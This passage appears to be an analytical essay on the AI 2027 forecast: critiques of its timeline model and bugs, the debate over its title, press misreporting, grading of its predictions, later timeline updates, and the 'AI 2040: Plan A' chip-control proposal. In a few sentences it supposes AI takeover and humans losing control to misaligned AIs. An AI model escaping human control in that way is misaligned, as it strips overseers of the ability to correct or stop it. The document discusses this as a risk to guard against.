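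That is a fair answer to the sloth, but the date still depends on the 10%, which was a guess. Lifland later tried to check it against his own experience of programming. When he compared the jump from one hour to four with the jump from one week to four, his intuitions implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. When he compared weeks with years, they implied about 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve would reach infinity after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. On AXRP, he said the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations.

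Past data cannot settle how fast AI will improve. The critic titotal fitted two simple curves to METR's results almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches tasks of infinite length and the other reaches tasks that take a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited the project's own blog.

The team still held that the doublings get shorter. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. It also argued that very long projects depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to another. Lifland now gives this kind of curve about 90% weight, though his newer model still produces later dates than the original.

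titotal also ran the model backwards and noticed that it implied AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. The cause was a bug. The authors had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once it reached the level of a superhuman coder. The code put the halfway figure at about 3.1, when Lifland had intended about 1.9. Fixing this moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder back by nine months.

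The more complex model, which the authors preferred, had a different problem. Its write-up described a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The AI Futures Project replied that the write-up included those dates and a reason for departing from the curve. It agreed that the explanation was unclear and rewrote it. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had omitted the dates.

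The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections. Those corrections, along with a few small ones of the team's own, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That is a large change for a model that had looked so precise, but 30% still supports AI 2027's claim that 2027 was a serious possibility.

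The most embarrassing error was in a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed METR's data and a curve that climbed to tasks lasting years by March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph with results for new AI models, which they presented as weak evidence for the forecast. titotal discovered that the forecasting model had not produced the curve. The team had drawn a simplified one, in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, and Lifland had run out of time to replace it. The team later found a bug in the simplified curve, apologised, and added real runs of the model to the graph.

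The AI Futures Project thought titotal exaggerated the importance of this mistake. The curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AI models' results would have looked like stronger evidence of fast progress if they had been compared with a real run. But readers had no way of knowing that, and they could reasonably take the curve for the model's forecast.

The team had largely settled the story's dates before it built the final models, so the models gave the story less independent support than their place on the website suggested. After the critique, the team added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". If the notice had been there at the launch, much of the charge of false rigour would have been weaker.

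### Using a story that is probably wrong

titotal's deeper objection was to people making serious life decisions on the basis of such a model. titotal advised them to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at first and pays off over a career. That person might put a 10% chance on AGI arriving before graduation and decide to go anyway. But anyone who refuses to consider the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far off.

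A writer on AI governance who accepted many of titotal's technical points replied that most people are doing almost nothing about AI, so if the future is extremely uncertain, underreaction is the more common mistake. The writer argued that even staying in the same job is a bet on how the future will go. In policy, there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should perhaps seek influence with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise.

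A commenter on the critique argued that a bad model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. This is a good reason to be careful with choices that are hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to avoid saving a little less or spending a few years on AI safety.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project proposed a use for scenarios that does not require them to be probable. It argued that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each point what happens next. "Beat China", for example, leaves open what the winner should do with a one-year lead. A law making AI companies liable for harm may be useful early on, but it does little for OpenBrain's dilemma over Agent-4, because nobody will be left to enforce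 it if the AI takes over.

The team found a gap in its own plans by writing its next scenario. It wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what it considered urgent in the real world.

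The conjunction fallacy matters less when a scenario is used to test a policy, because a scenario can reveal a policy's weaknesses even if it never comes true. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. The danger is that policymakers will prepare for one future and neglect the others. The AI Futures Project called this perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and noted that writers may overestimate how likely a future is because they have imagined it in detail.

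The team's remedy is to write several scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science did so in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It chose six major uncertainties about AI, combined them in different ways and wrote five contrasting futures for officials to test policies against. Having five makes it harder for readers to mistake any one of them for the forecast.

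## Did putting a year in the title damage the credibility of AI safety?

Officials can test a policy against five futures without knowing which one will arrive, but AI 2027 put a single year in its title, and many people will judge it by what happens in that year. The fear is that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, opponents of regulation will dismiss the whole case for caution. That wouldn't follow, since an AI that nobody can control is as dangerous in 2035 as in 2027, but a date is much easier to check than a claim about what goals an AI will develop.

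Yudkowsky objected on LessWrong that the title meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains "at the expense of more cooperative actors". The cooperative actors were presumably people who warn about AI without naming a year and who would lose credibility too. He had long told colleagues to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had hinted at dates himself, for example in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030.

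Opponents of AI safety do use missed forecasts to discredit it. Bolt (2026) did so in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, a September 2026 piece for the conservative site Townhall. He treated the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists' jobs as a lesson in what "doomerism" gets wrong, though that prediction has no bearing on whether developers can control AI. Vance could have made a similar argument from AI 2027 when he opposed slowing AI down that month, but he attacked the AI companies' motives instead.

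Kokotajlo told Yudkowsky that the team would probably have chosen another title if he had complained before the launch. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project. In an internal survey, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay, first and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". One commenter objected that that title would have misdescribed the scenario, which spends about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like. Another doubted that any of the alternatives would have attracted as much attention.

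The computer scientist Boaz Barak told Kokotajlo not to worry much. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody thinks of it as a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against the team, and that if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better. This seems right about the extremes, but it is harder to judge if AI has plainly changed a great deal by 2028 without anything like the story's intelligence explosion.

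Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that anyone who believes AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and correct them if AGI doesn't arrive. This defence depends on whether the authors believed AGI was that close.

### How the authors' forecasts moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median years for AGI. The last row of this table adds the project's estimate that in spring 2026 both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

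| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland therefore wrote the first draft of a story about 2027 when his median estimate for AGI was 2038. Kokotajlo did expect AGI in 2027 at that point, and had since late 2022. He moved his estimate to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, persuaded him that AI systems that did well on benchmarks were still some way from doing real work. By November he was saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

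Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit well with the complaint, often made by critics of AI forecasts, that AGI is always the same number of years away. His median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass the point of no return by 2030, and his median for AGI has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. But someone who first heard of him through AI 2027 would have seen only the period when the date slipped by about two and a half years in nine months.

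### The January 2026 headlines

The delayed timeline became news after the team released a new forecasting model in December 2025. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner ran much the same story under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The story opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The business magazine Inc. said he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. In AI 2027, nobody dies until 2030, and in one of the two endings the AI doesn't kill people at all.

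The AI Futures Project replied that the coverage contained three errors. Several newspapers implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with the new model's central estimate, although these are different statistics. And the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and these gave later dates than Kokotajlo's.

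The second error made the change look much larger than it was. Lifland said on AXRP that both men's modal (most likely) years were still around 2028 or 2029, so comparing the old and new modes would have shown a delay of a year or two. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The newspapers were nevertheless right that the authors now expected AGI later, but the team had made it easy to misjudge how much later. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians or new modes "very prominently". Lifland also conceded on AXRP that the name was "definitely a contributing factor" in people's focus on the date. A journalist who sees 2027 in the title and a date in the 2030s on the authors' newest website will naturally assume that the forecast moved by the difference. The launch-day post and the scenario's footnotes contained the information needed to avoid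 this mistake, but few readers check a title against the footnotes.

The confusion continued into October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on the site Auton AI News, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both years were wrong, and his forecast had been getting earlier since the spring. Voss used the supposed delay to support the view that current AI methods are running into limits, which is the kind of use Yudkowsky feared.

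### How accurate has the scenario been?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In AI 2027, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more realistic because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

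The 65% is an average of very different results. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 an AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers held up, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

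Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, but they didn't choose the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given them 75%, and using the median prediction would have given them 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside check posted on LessWrong, was more favorable. It found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, though it acknowledged that the earliest predictions were the easiest to verify.

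The most damaging result concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which the scenario's plot depends on. A sceptical blogger pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. This matters because data centres can grow and test scores can improve without an intelligence explosion.

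By July, with more data, the team had revised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, depending on the method. They thought the story's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened. The part about mid-2026, in which China merges its leading AI projects, was less accurate. Their largest numerical error was predicting much more public concern about AI than the survey they were tracking showed.

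A forecast can predict progress too early and still be more accurate than other forecasts. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

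Todd called AI 2027 one of the most accurate of these forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd took his overall figure for the scenario's pace, 70–90%, from the authors' own estimate, so it isn't an independent assessment. He also noted that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Most of the accurate forecasts therefore concern what AI can do and what its makers earn, and the more dramatic half of AI 2027 is still untested.

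### The forecasts return to 2027

Three months after the headlines about a delay, the authors' forecasts began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would have to manage from three years of work to one.

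The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, using a new method simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times normal. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the date in spring 2028. All three inputs were partly guesses, but two other methods gave him similar dates.

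The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it "looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On the measure that had lagged badly in February, reality was now five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's model.

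The update said all its authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. It defined this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Other people who follow AI closely thought this went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and argued that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is a bad plan.

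Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argued that the findings concern the automation of AI research and offer no evidence that an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. He also thought Anthropic had probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

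Tadepalli's third argument was about self-reports. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, which he calculated corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

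Kokotajlo restated his position on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel, the host, introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that unless the companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years, which is not the same as everyone dying. He thought full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and might instead come in 2028 or 2029.

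In his written summary of the episode, Patel says more bluntly that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Even a sympathetic host who had interviewed him before turned a probability just above 50% into an expectation, so the title can't be the only reason people drop the caveats from his forecasts.

Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought that even the lower probability required a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if the countries may need a treaty. If they are right, the case for caution depends less on the exact year than people arguing about the title seem to assume.

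Press coverage had changed too. Ten months after the stories of a delayed doomsday, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the defence news site Defense One, ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on how to be a responsible sceptic, argued that it was unfair to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, partly because some had impressive forecasting records.

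The damage up to December 2026 looks small. The title helped produce about a week of misleading headlines and an error that was still circulating in October, but there is no sign that it made people less willing to listen to arguments about AI safety. The main test is still to come, and the authors have more at stake than they did at the launch. In April 2025 they could say that 2027 was earlier than any of their medians for AGI. If 2027 turns out to be uneventful, they will also have to explain the November 2026 forecast.

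### What the authors changed

Besides adding the note about modal and median years to the AI 2027 front page, the team made the forecasting model's website show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default, because journalists attributed whatever the site displayed to him. It also decided to publish updates roughly every quarter. Frequent updates make it harder to present any one change as a retreat and leave a public record of shifts both earlier and later, but they also give journalists more dates to confuse.

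Kokotajlo and colleagues published their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it. The words "Plan A" mark the scenario as a recommendation, but someone who sees only "AI 2027" and "AI 2040" could easily conclude that the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

The plan depends on a deal between the US and China that neither has to trust the other to keep. As Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training AI on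 the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI together, stop for some years at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The plan is a recommendation, so a missed date can't refute it. Alexander said it was meant as a floor, so that voters could ask whether a politician's proposal for AI would lead to an outcome at least as good. One early commenter did object that it assumed politicians would come to see AI and China as a single problem, when most treat the two separately. Alexander did not sign it as a co-author this time, partly because he wrote less of it and partly so that he could discuss it freely without causing the team public relations trouble.

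It is hard to say whether *AI 2040* reached as many people as *AI 2027*. Its announcement received 200 likes and 53 comments on the team's blog, about as many as the November forecast update, but these figures can't be compared directly with the million visits *AI 2027* received in its first few weeks.

The public bets make Kokotajlo and colleagues accountable in a way that a correction on a website does not. The team named the judges in advance. Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will decide Basch's bet about superhuman coders. A panel drawn from Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AIs of the day will judge whether AI 2027 was less accurate than the 2021 essay. Kulveit accepted odds at which he needs an 89% chance of being right to break even.

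The bets are small, and the team noticed that most of those people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Basch's bet also runs to the end of 2028, so the team could win it even if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

In August 2026, the AI 2027 team also decided to base its dates from then on on the fastest development technically possible, which will make its forecasts harder to judge. It had never been clear about whether earlier dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The change is reasonable, since the team is campaigning for a slowdown and wants its forecasts to show what would happen without one. But if companies do slow down and 2027 passes quietly, nobody will be able to tell for certain whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.
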